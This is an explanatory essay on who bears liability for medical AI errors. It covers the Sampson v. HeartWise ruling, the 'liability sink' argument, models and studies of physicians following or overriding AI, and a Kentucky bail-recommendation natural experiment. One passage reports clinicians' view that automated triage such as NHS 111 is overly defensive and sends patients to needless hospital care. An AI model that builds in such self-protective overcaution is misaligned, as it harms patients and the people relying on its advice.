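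## Sampson v. HeartWise and why claims reach the clinician before the developer

The mock jurors who judged radiologists had no way to blame the software's developer, but in a real case a patient's family can sue the developer too. Alicia Sampson's husband Joshua died in 2015, aged 29, soon after a heart-screening program reported normal results. She sued the program's developer, the clinic that used it and the clinic's two doctors. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court decided which of her allegations could go ahead.

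According to the opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, published on Justia, Joshua Sampson's father had died at 56 of a congenital defect in the right ventricle, one of the heart's two main pumping chambers, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic through Isaac Health, which licensed a screening program from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas.

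In August 2015 the clinic's staff gave Sampson the full set of tests and sent the measurements to Austin. HeartWise employees entered them into the company's software, which labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". The employees then sent back a report. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed it. Saylor read the EKG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and judged it normal. The ultrasound covered only the left ventricle, although the father's defect had been in the right one. Saylor testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film while Sampson was alive.

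A nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and his mother on 18 September. The report listed the ultrasound measurements as normal and recommended changes to his weight, diet and smoking. His mother testified that he asked whether he was healthy and could get on with his life, and that the nurse practitioner said yes. He collapsed and died 17 days later. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition that had disturbed his heart's rhythm.

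HeartWise's software checked patients' numbers against protocols that a doctor at the University of Minnesota had developed. It was not AI in today's sense. Alicia Sampson alleged that the company advertised "proprietary algorithms" drawing on decades of data, but the opinion describes nothing that learns from examples. The case still matters for AI because HeartWise argued that its program only informs doctors, who make the decisions, and almost any company that sells decision-support software could argue the same.

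### Which claims survived

The trial judge had granted summary judgment to every defendant, which means ruling for them without a trial. The Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling:

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Fails | Goes ahead |
| Isaac Health, the clinic | Goes ahead | Fails |
| Nixon and Saylor, the doctors | Goes ahead | Not alleged |

The negligence claims against the clinic and doctors survived on procedural grounds. The clinic and doctors had never asked for summary judgment on negligence, so the trial judge should not have granted it. Two justices would have let that ruling stand because Alicia Sampson had not first asked the trial judge to correct the error. The court did not consider whether the doctors had been careless, so its decision doesn't establish that doctors are liable for a program's mistakes. Sampson also presented no evidence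 that the program had made a mistake.

Sampson's widow claimed that HeartWise's website had fraudulently misled her husband about what the program could detect. His mother recalled the family looking at the site together before they made their appointments, though she didn't know what he had read. The majority thought a jury could conclude from this that the website had helped to persuade him. Justice Cook disagreed, pointing out that Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister and had not ticked the box for the internet. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because he saw its sign and brochures only after he had arrived for his tests.

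### How the contract limited the developer's duty

HeartWise's licensing agreement with the clinic was central to its defence against the negligence claim. Under the agreement, HeartWise would process reports "to aid physician in patient care", while the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Another clause left the clinic free to practise medicine as it had before. HeartWise compared its program to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets.

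Joshua Sampson was not a party to this agreement, but it still affected what HeartWise owed him. In Alabama, a company that takes on a duty under a contract can owe the same duty to outsiders if it is foreseeable that a breach would injure them. Alicia Sampson cited a case in which the court had applied this rule to the distributor of a hotel vending machine that electrocuted a child. But the rule can also help a developer, because one that agrees to do less for the clinic also owes less to the patient. HeartWise had agreed to enter data and run its software, not to diagnose anyone.

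The contract did not give HeartWise immunity. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols. But the complaint alleged no error in either. On appeal, Alicia Sampson argued that HeartWise had chosen an inadequate set of tests, but that was not in her complaint, and her experts had not called the design negligent. Her cardiologist blamed the clinic for using a program built for people in their fifties on a man of 29, and said he was not criticising HeartWise. A patient who could show that the software's thresholds were wrong would have a much stronger claim.

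On this evidence, the doctors don't look like a moral crumple zone. They knew Sampson's age and could have ordered a complete heart ultrasound, and their own clinic had the film that nobody interpreted. HeartWise may have contributed through its brochure, which claimed that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. The company promised patients much more than it promised the clinic, and it stayed in the lawsuit because of its promises to patients.

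### The liability-sink argument

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that the law could leave clinicians answering for AI errors over which they have little control. The term comes from the heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Their argument is mainly about England and has four premises: the clinician must accept or replace the AI's output, cannot inspect how the AI produced it, is easier to sue than the developer, and has an employer who can pay. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, declared his own potential liability as a competing interest.

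#### Accepting or replacing the output

Lawton and colleagues describe a system that recommends starting insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept the recommendation or decide differently, perhaps because of what the patient wants. NHS England's guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision, so it has much the same effect as HeartWise's contract. Companies also have a commercial reason to leave the decision to the doctor, because a product that supports clinicians is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one that diagnoses patients.

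This premise is true of only some systems. Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that most AI in radiology highlights areas of a scan and suggests possible diagnoses, while the radiologist still writes the report. Other systems work without a clinician. Sánchez describes one that screens for eye disease with no specialist checking its results. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease.

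Doctors have real power to replace the AI's recommendation, so having to choose isn't unfair in itself. Lawton and colleagues compare clinicians to Tesla drivers whose Autopilot, in many collisions, gave up control less than a second before impact, but a doctor deciding whether to start insulin has far longer. It matters more whether the doctor has good grounds for choosing.

#### Checking an output without seeing the reasoning

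A doctor using the diabetes system may not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. But doctors have long relied on tools they cannot inspect, and Lawton and colleagues give the example of machines that interpret EKGs automatically. A doctor doesn't need to know how a blood test works to use it well, as long as she knows how often it is wrong and for which patients.

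Sánchez points out that AI is harder to handle than laboratory analysers and monitors because it often supplies an interpretation, whereas they supply data for the clinician to interpret. Even HeartWise's simple software did some interpreting when it labelled a measurement "normal", and the nurse practitioner apparently passed that on as a clean bill of health.

So the premise is too broad. A radiologist can't see why the software marked a patch but can look at the patch. A doctor given a patient's predicted ten-year risk of a heart attack has much less to check it against. The premise is most convincing in cases like that, especially if the hospital hasn't told the doctor how well the system performs on similar patients. But doctors who have evidence to check may still check it badly. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from an AI misled physicians despite their training in AI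 literacy.

#### Suing the clinician instead of the developer

The strongest reason to expect claims to reach the clinician before the developer is that product liability claims are hard to win. In England, the patient must identify and prove a defect, which could require costly expert work on software that even its developers may struggle to explain. Even where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software, it assesses the product as supplied, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. The producer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

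Maliha and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* that American rulings on healthcare software are inconsistent. One court dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient couldn't show how its error messages and breakdown had caused his injuries. Another upheld a jury's award against a developer whose software caused a catheter to keep destroying heart tissue. Courts have also generally been reluctant to reduce a doctor's liability when a drug company gave inadequate warnings, and many are unwilling to excuse malpractice on the grounds that a manufacturer or technician made a mistake.

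However, a patient who sues the clinician must prove that careful treatment would have prevented the harm, so Lawton and colleagues go too far when they write that such a claim does not require extensive proof of causation. She does not have to trace the harm back through the software, though. Although the clinician is easy to sue, the claim may still fail if the court accepts that relying on the AI was reasonable.

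#### Reaching an employer who can pay

If a patient proves that an NHS hospital doctor was negligent, the hospital is vicariously liable as the employer, so the patient can be confident that someone will pay. NHS Resolution confirmed in September 2026 that its schemes cover negligence claims over care that involves AI. The cover applies even if staff used AI in ways the hospital had not approved, provided they were treating NHS patients in the course of their employment.

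The premise is weaker where doctors own the business or work for themselves. Nixon and Saylor owned their clinic, and many British general practitioners are partners in their practices. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, quotes NHS England guidance that practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from AI tools that transcribe consultations.

The first three premises suggest that liability will fall on the clinician, but the fourth means that the clinician often won't pay. In an NHS hospital, the health service is the financial liability sink, so the argument has to rest on other harms to the clinician.

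### What remains when someone else pays

Vicarious liability requires the court to decide that the employee was negligent, even if the employer pays the damages. The patient could instead sue the hospital for its own failures, such as not training staff to use the system, without having to prove that any particular clinician was at fault. But Lawton and colleagues observe that medical negligence law still focuses on the individual.

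In England and Wales, a clinician held liable can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The clinician must show that the developer is also liable, and the developer may have excluded such claims by contract. Even a successful claim would leave the finding of negligence against the clinician in place. In Alabama, courts award only punitive damages for wrongful death, so an award against the doctors in Sampson would formally punish them even if an insurer paid it.

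Professional discipline also falls on doctors personally, because they must serve any suspension themselves even if an insurer pays the damages. Under General Medical Council guidance quoted in HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers, doctors are "responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI". Criminal charges are rarer but more serious. NHS Resolution's schemes do not cover a clinician's defence against gross negligence charges that arise from a wilful departure from the hospital's processes.

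Errors can also distress clinicians, who often feel responsible for harm to a patient even when the organisation was at fault. Some develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Researchers call these distressed clinicians "second victims". Learning from a mistake can help them recover, and Lawton and colleagues expect this to be harder when nobody can explain why the AI went wrong. They predict that many clinicians would learn not to use it. The prediction is plausible but untested, since the research they cite is about medical errors in general. A doctor might also feel less guilty about missing a tumour if the software had missed it too.

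*AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) reports research by MDDUS, which defends doctors against claims and complaints, that found some doctors worry clinicians would have to answer for errors in AI output. Fitness to Practise News reports in *AI healthcare regulation report highlights need for professional standards and clear accountability* (2026) that the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants to separate the responsibilities of developers, providers and practitioners, partly so that frontline clinicians do not become the default focus when technology fails.

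### Claims and complaints so far

AI seldom appears in American court decisions, so researchers have had to study cases about older software. According to Stanford Medicine, Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) drew on more than 800 tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence. The cases involved both AI and conventional software, inside and outside healthcare, but Mello and Guha still called the signals from case law "somewhat faint". In 2026, HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* still found no clear framework in the cases against AI developers.

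In England, no relevant case has yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI, according to NHS Resolution's guidance. The guidance lists questions a court might ask, such as whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately and whether anyone disregarded the system's known limitations. A court could fault the hospital as easily as the doctor for disregarding those limitations.

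Complaints to regulators are easier to count. HSJ reported in July 2026 that the General Medical Council (GMC) had received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' alleged inappropriate use of AI, each about a different doctor. The GMC closed six at the first assessment and investigated two, one of which was still open. It received six more complaints, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. The Nursing and Midwifery Council had received five referrals since the start of 2025, and one had led to a full investigation.

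The GMC assessed 13,465 concerns about doctors in 2025, and only about one in 1,700 involved AI. It closed roughly 90% of all concerns because they did not meet the threshold for a full investigation. The complaints about AI aren't necessarily examples of a liability sink, because a doctor who uses a tool without permission, or never reads what it produced, may deserve the complaint.

The lack of judgments doesn't show that clinicians are safe from liability. Sampson died in 2015, his widow sued in 2017, and in 2023 the courts were still deciding which of her allegations could go to trial. On that timetable, a patient harmed by an AI system in 2026 might wait until 2034 for a similar ruling. NHS Resolution warns that harm from some AI devices might also take several years to become apparent. Many claims will settle before a judge rules on who was at fault, and some patients will never learn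 that their doctor used AI.

AI may also reduce the total number of claims against clinicians, even if they take most of the blame for the errors that remain. Stanford HAI (2024) points out that older decision-support software has helped healthcare organisations prevent injuries and malpractice claims. In a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. However, the cancers most likely to lead to a claim are those that appear between a clear result and the next screening. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

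## Physicians who follow, override or avoid AI to protect themselves

Very few courts have ruled on claims about medical AI, but physicians can change how they work well before the courts clarify their liability. To avoid blame, they may reject AI advice (a defensive override) or follow it (defensive compliance). Either decision is defensive if the physician would have chosen differently without the risk of blame, even if it turns out well for the patient.

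Defensive decisions are hard to count. One radiologist may dismiss an AI's mark because the tissue looks normal, and another because he fears a complaint about a needless biopsy, but their reports will look the same.

Defensive medicine, which is much older than AI, has a "positive" and a "negative" form. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, describe the positive form as doing more, such as ordering extra tests, and the negative form as restricting one's practice and sending patients to other specialists. Ordering another scan because of a doubtful AI flag could be positive defensive medicine, and refusing to use AI on difficult cases is close to the negative form. In a survey they cite, 78% of American physicians agreed strongly that it was becoming riskier to rely on clinical judgment instead of diagnostic tests. They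 also cite research showing that physicians misjudge their legal risk and that policy changes do little to correct this. Physicians' beliefs about the law may therefore affect patients more than the law itself does.

### When self-protection favours following the AI

A hypothetical example shows how blame could push a physician either to follow AI advice or to override it. Suppose a physician cares only about the consequences for himself, and the AI's advice has a probability *q* of being right. He suffers harm *F* if he follows wrong advice and harm *O* if he overrides right advice. These harms include lawsuits, complaints and damage to his reputation.

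If he follows the advice, his expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *F*. If he overrides it, his expected cost is *q* × *O*. Following therefore has the lower expected cost when *q* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *O*).

| Personal costs | He follows if *q* is above | Advice 40% likely to be right | Advice 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *O* | 0.5 | Overrides | Follows |
| *O* = 3*F* | 0.25 | **Follows** | Follows |
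| *F* = 3*O* | 0.75 | Overrides | **Overrides** |

If following wrong AI advice and overriding correct advice would harm a patient equally, the patient does best when the physician follows any advice that is more likely right than wrong. A physician protecting himself does this when the two errors would also harm him equally. If wrongly overriding would harm him three times as much as wrongly following, he follows some advice that is probably wrong (defensive compliance). If the ratio is reversed, he overrides some advice that is probably right (defensive override).

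The earlier legal analysis of nonstandard advice is an extreme case. If giving the standard dose always protects the physician, *O* is zero and the threshold is 1, so he overrides the AI unless he is certain it is right. The mock-jury experiments suggest a higher *O* and therefore a lower threshold. Reading only the legal analysis might make a physician too sceptical of AI, while reading only the jury studies might make him too ready to follow it.

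The probability *q* has to describe the patient at hand, not the AI's average performance. In the earlier mammogram example, only about 9% of the marks were real cancers. A radiologist with no other information would recall a marked patient to protect himself only if missing a cancer would hurt him at least ten times as much as a needless recall, which is quite plausible. But a missed cancer is also far worse for the patient than a needless recall, so recalling her may simply be good medicine. Compliance is defensive only when the physician's threshold is lower than the one that would be best for the patient.

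A more accurate AI would end many defensive overrides, since *q* would more often exceed a threshold such as 0.75, but the remaining ones would be more harmful. Medical Economics describes a JAMA essay which argues that, in some parts of healthcare, AI alone may soon outperform physicians who use it. Where that is true, physicians who overrule the AI will usually make the patient's care worse, whatever their reasons.

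### Consulting the AI when it is likely to agree

The rule assumes that the physician has already seen the advice, but he may be able to avoid seeing it. Dai and Singh built a mathematical model of the choice between seeing the advice and avoiding it, using the example of the cancer patient who needs either the standard dose or a much higher one.

The physician first estimates how likely the standard dose is to be right, then decides whether to consult the AI. Suppose the AI recommends the right dose 90% of the time. If the physician was 80% sure of the standard dose and the AI recommends the high dose, his confidence in the standard dose should fall to about 31%, so he should prescribe the high dose. If he was 98% sure, his confidence should fall only to about 84%, and he should still prescribe the standard dose.

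Consulting the AI also has drawbacks for the patient, such as a loss of privacy or higher insurance premiums. A physician who cared only about patients would therefore use it only when unsure, because otherwise it could not change the decision.

The physician in the model also cares about money and lawsuits. An insurer pays him a fee for using the AI, which gives him a reason to consult it even when he has already made up his mind, but liability limits how often he does so. Suppose he is nearly certain that the patient needs the high dose and will prescribe it whatever the AI recommends. If he is wrong, the dose injures her. There is a 90% chance that the AI had recommended the standard dose, which her lawyer could use against him, and a 10% chance that it had made the same mistake, which would help his defence.

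Dai and Singh assume that the help and the damage are equally large. If the physician turns out to be wrong, the expected damage from consulting the AI is then 80% (90% minus 10%) of the cost of a contradictory recommendation. Suppose that cost is $1,000 and the fee is worth $40 to him after other costs. He gains from consulting the AI if his chance of being wrong is below 5%, because 5% of 80% of $1,000 is $40. If he has slightly more doubt, he prescribes the high dose without consulting it. At higher levels of doubt, he consults the AI again only once its advice could change his mind.

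So the fee makes it profitable to consult the AI in easy cases, and liability discourages him from consulting it in some harder ones, where it is more likely to help the patient. Greater accuracy can make this worse. If the AI were right only 75% of the time, the same physician would consult it whenever his chance of being wrong was below 8%. He uses the more accurate system for fewer of these patients because, if he is wrong, it is more likely to have contradicted him.

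A physician may also avoid the AI when he leans towards the standard dose. The advice is useful only if he would act on a recommendation for the high dose, and acting on it exposes him to a lawsuit. If the high dose also brings him little extra income, he may give some patients the standard dose without consulting the AI, even though it might have improved the decision.

Insurers could pay the fee only when the physician follows the advice. In the model, they prefer this arrangement because it reduces pointless use. But it also makes the physician follow the AI for a wider range of patients, since he knows the patient must pay if he doesn't.

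Dai and Singh derived these predictions from a model and did not test them on real physicians. The model assumes that a physician can estimate his own chance of being wrong, that a court will see what the AI recommended, and that he can choose not to consult the AI. The last assumption may be realistic for a dosing program, but many hospitals run AI on every scan. Radiologists there can ignore the result, but they can't stop the AI from producing it.

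### What physicians say about blame

Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians, about an imaginary AI program that recommends drug doses. They asked about mistakes and confidence without mentioning the law, so that any legal worries would come from the physicians themselves. Nine said they would look first at the patient's information, then at a standard medical algorithm, and then use the AI's recommendation as a final check.

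According to Mansi and Riedl, most of the ten physicians would completely disregard an AI that disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. The quotations they print are better evidence that physicians would disregard the AI than that liability would be the reason. One physician would "definitely defer to what I've been reliably using". Another imagined disliking all of the AI's suggestions and ignoring them, with "no harm no foul". Both may simply have trusted their own judgment more than the AI.

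Other remarks were clearly about the law. One physician worried that a lawyer might ask why they had rejected a recommendation and how well they knew the guidelines behind it. Another said of prescribing in general that "it's still 100% on me" and felt safer after documenting a specialist's opinion. None of the physicians could say whether documenting an AI's opinion would offer the same protection.

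*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, reports interviews with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in one American health system. One of the hypothetical tools they discussed flags patients at risk of suicide. A family doctor wondered what would happen if the tool flagged a patient who then seemed safe in conversation but later died. A psychiatrist feared the opposite mistake, saying that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. The family doctor's worry corresponds to *O* in the rule, and the psychiatrist's to *F*.

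A third doctor pointed out that a flag is useless without a counsellor to send the patient to. Such a flag could expose the doctor to more blame for the patient's death without giving him any more power to prevent it, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

British clinicians seemed less concerned about the law. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 of them, mostly general practitioners, about choosing an antidepressant for a patient with several other illnesses. Three worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation. Two thought the AI might protect them by documenting the reasons for their choice. Eleven would be comfortable trusting it if it suggested a familiar treatment. This is similar to using AI for confirmation, but familiar treatments are also reassuring for medical reasons.

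Half of the 20 feared that the AI itself would be too defensive. They had seen this in NHS 111, the national advice service, and blamed its automated questions for overtreatment. One described a patient with a bump on the skin whom the system had sent to hospital with suspected meningitis. Developers can also be blamed, and they may make their software cautious to protect themselves. If a physician then follows the software for self-protection, the patient's care becomes even more defensive.

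The physicians in all three studies had volunteered to talk about AI, and they discussed hypothetical tools. The interviews show that physicians can imagine being blamed for either choice, but not how often the prospect of blame would change their decisions.

### The expectation of perfect judgment

Christopher Myers, a management professor, and two co-authors think that exposing physicians to blame both for following AI and for overriding it is harmful in itself. They argue in JAMA Health Forum (summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025) that hospitals expect physicians to use AI to reduce errors, but leave it to them to know when to override it and when to defer to it. A physician can rely on the AI when it is wrong or fail to rely on it when it is right, and often can't see how it reached its answer. They call this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" and warn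 that it could lead to burnout and more errors.

Shefali Patil, quoted in Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* (2025), said that physicians are being forced to "flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can’t fully explain". The law does not require flawless interpretation, since even a reasonably competent physician sometimes trusts the wrong advice. But jurors already know how the decision turned out, so physicians may well feel that only the right answer will protect them.

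The article also relies on research in which people consistently considered the physician more liable than the hospital, the AI's vendor or the regulator. However, participants in the manual-mode experiments held the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the human.

Under the threshold rule, if the penalties for both mistakes double, the threshold stays the same, so the physician follows and overrides the AI exactly as before. But his expected penalty doubles even when he makes the better choice. Avoiding the AI altogether becomes more attractive if he would then be judged only on ordinary care. Harsher blame for both mistakes could therefore lead physicians to use AI less without making them any better at judging its advice.

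Myers and his co-authors want hospitals to track how patients fare when physicians follow or reject the AI's advice, and to share the results with the physicians. They also recommend checklists and practice on simulated patients. These measures would give physicians a better estimate of *q*. That would help those who misjudge the AI, but not those who know its advice is probably right and reject it out of fear.

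### Radiologists at work

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months observing 40 radiologists at a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI to look for lung and breast cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. They formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, and the two usually differed.

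They felt accountable for the final decision. A lung radiologist said that nobody would read a scan less closely because of the AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". A breast radiologist said that if an area concerned her but the AI classified it as normal, she could not use the AI's result to justify skipping a biopsy. This fits the rule with a high *F*, because if she skipped the biopsy she would be following the AI and might miss a cancer. But a careful doctor with no fear of blame might do the same.

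Radiologists in all three departments were responsible for their diagnoses, so accountability alone can't explain why they used AI differently. Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their opinions after examining the AI's results. The breast radiologists mostly dismissed its extra marks, which is the opposite of following AI to protect themselves. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the departments differed because of time pressure, the usefulness of the AI and the amount of detail in the images. They list perceived legal risk among the influences that weren't apparent in this hospital but that others should study.

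*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is a much larger study that follows radiologists over several years. It covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs and can kill within hours. The scans came from a hospital system that introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and 62,915 of them were taken after the introduction. The AI checked each of these later scans and displayed an orange alert if it detected a clot.

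Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they diagnosed one anyway in only 2–3% of scans throughout.

Radiologists varied widely around this average. Those at the 95th percentile for rejecting alerts rejected about 65% in the first year, 30% by the second and about 50% by the fifth. The typical radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. Women rejected 11.6% of alerts on average and men 18.0%, while years of experience made no clear difference.

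### Learning, trust or self-protection

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the growing agreement. Radiologists may have learned from patients' later results that the alerts were usually right. They may have come to trust the AI too much and stopped checking it carefully. Or they may have agreed with it to avoid missing a clot and being held liable. Each explanation predicts something slightly different:

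| Explanation | Correct alerts | False alerts | What should affect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Accepted more often | Rejected as often as before, or more | Feedback about earlier patients |
| Too much trust | Accepted more often | Accepted more often | Workload and time pressure |
| Self-protection | Accepted more often | Accepted more often | The cost of a missed clot to the radiologist |

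The study can't separate these explanations, because it measures whether radiologists agreed with the AI, not which was right. Follow-up scans provide only weak evidence. When a radiologist had rejected an alert and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI never disagreed in the same way again. But only 3.8% of all patients scanned with AI had another scan that soon, and treatment can dissolve a clot between scans.

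The diagnosis rate makes it less likely that radiologists began accepting false alerts in large numbers. The AI raised an alert on about 10.7% of scans, so a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% of alerts would add roughly two diagnoses per 100 scans if nothing else changed. Yet radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.11% of scans before they had the AI and 10.25% afterwards. However, the rate varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, and this variation or other changes could have hidden an increase.

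Some evidence suggests that trust grows with use. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a 2026 study based on invented cases, physicians who had used AI before were more confident in their decisions and thought better of AI tools. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that automation bias is worse under time pressure or a heavy workload. In the embolism study, the average radiologist read 5.3 scans for embolism a month before the AI was introduced and 10.4 afterwards. However, rejection rates did not differ reliably between day, evening and night shifts, or between weekdays and weekends.

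Self-protection alone does not explain the timing well. Rejections were highest on the first day of the rollout, when a radiologist could already have been sued for missing a clot that the AI had caught. Fear of blame could explain the decline in rejections only if radiologists became more aware of this risk over the next two years, perhaps through colleagues or hospital reviews of missed cases. It is also unclear why the most resistant radiologists would later have become less afraid. Learning is a simpler explanation for the early fall in rejections, though fear may have contributed.

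The rejections could also have causes other than fear. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, clinicians may rely too little on an algorithm because they distrust it or feel it restricts their professional judgment. A high override rate is therefore no better evidence of defensive medicine than a high agreement rate.

### How much evidence isolates fear of blame

None of these studies varied the consequences physicians would face for a mistake while keeping the AI's advice the same, so they cannot show that fear of blame changes decisions. The mock-jury researchers expect radiologists to order unnecessary tests because they are afraid to disagree with AI, but none of these studies counted such tests.

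*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports the closest experiment, though it did not involve physicians. For each of 50 blurred pictures, 220 paid American participants identified the object, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. Everyone had a short video call with the researcher afterwards to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half, chosen at random, knew in advance that the researcher would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

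Participants who expected the review used the AI's answers 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The instructions did not suggest that using AI was good or bad, and the review could not affect anyone's pay. These participants seem to have given up some accuracy, and part of their chance of a bonus, to avoid looking dependent on the AI in front of a stranger.

This is good evidence that the prospect of being judged can change how people use AI, but much weaker evidence about malpractice. The review was about relying on AI, whereas a lawsuit is about harming a patient. A hospital that reviewed every rejected alert might well push its staff in the opposite direction. Almog points out that AI advice, unlike a colleague's remark in a meeting, leaves a lasting record that others can check. The physician who feared having to explain a rejected recommendation in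 court was worried about this kind of record.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the gradual rollout of AI and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate how AI changes diagnoses and patients' health. This should help separate learning from excessive trust, but it won't isolate fear of blame unless the consequences of a mistake also differed between sites or changed over time. A hospital could test for fear of blame directly by randomly choosing which alerts will be reviewed if rejected, and telling radiologists before they decide. If radiologists accepted more false alerts when they expected a review, at least some of their agreement would be defensive.

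## Bail judges and tennis umpires: field data on experts whose errors become more or less costly

Two rule changes outside medicine come closer to isolating the effect of fear of blame. In 2011 Kentucky gave its bail judges official recommendations that may have made some mistakes easier to excuse, and in 2006 professional tennis began letting a computer overrule umpires in front of the crowd. Economists have studied both as natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the conditions for some decisions but not for similar ones.

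### Recommendations for judges who already knew the risk

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. The judge may require money bail, which the defendant must post to leave jail. Many defendants who can't raise the money stay there. In Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The judge then decides in a few minutes.

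The employee also calculates a risk score. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, lists the twelve questions that Kentucky used from March 2011. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. Scores of 0 to 5 meant a low risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, 6 to 13 a moderate risk and 14 to 24 a high risk. Judges could hear the risk level but not the score.

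In June 2011 a state law began to recommend that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". Following the recommendation would have been a big change for judges, because 90% of cases were low or moderate risk but they had been releasing defendants without money bail in only about a third of cases.

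In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) uses this law to separate the effect of an algorithm's recommendations from the effect of the risk information it provides. If recommendations matter only because they carry information about risk, the law should not have changed judges' decisions, because judges already had the risk levels. If recommendations matter because they shift blame, judges should have become more lenient in low-risk and moderate-risk cases.

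The second prediction comes from a model of a judge who cares only about reputation. A judge who releases someone risks public anger if that person commits a crime. A judge who keeps someone in jail risks less, because nobody can tell what the defendant would have done outside. Suppose that requiring money bail brings the judge 2 units of criticism on average, and a release that goes wrong brings 10. The judge then releases anyone whose risk of misconduct is below 20%. If the recommendation reduces the criticism for a bad release to 8 units, because the legislature takes some of the blame, the threshold rises to 25%. The same kind of rule applies to a physician who follows or overrides an AI.

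### What changed at the cut-off

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The sample excludes offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the law would also have changed the mix of those cases.

Releases without money bail in low-risk and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about 50% from a base of 31%. The increase appeared at every risk score from 0 to 13 but not among high-risk defendants.

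A narrower comparison uses defendants just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone who scored 13 is barely safer than someone who scored 14, but after June 2011 only the person who scored 13 received a recommendation. The two groups also had different risk labels and were not equally likely to have a felony record, so Albright measures how much more often defendants just below the line avoided money bail than those just above it, and compares that gap before and after the law. The table also shows the gap at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

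| Line between | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail 16% of the time, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%. But some of that increase may come from new information, because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. In the second row, the label's effect was 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the label in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40% for these marginal defendants.

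In earlier drafts, the estimated effect was 50%, and McKay's article, based on a draft from September 2024, repeats that figure for defendants just below the cut-off. In the April 2025 version, 50% is the unadjusted increase for all low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The adjusted range is more credible, but it still depends on less than three months of data from before the law and on the assumption that judges had used the label equally often at both lines.

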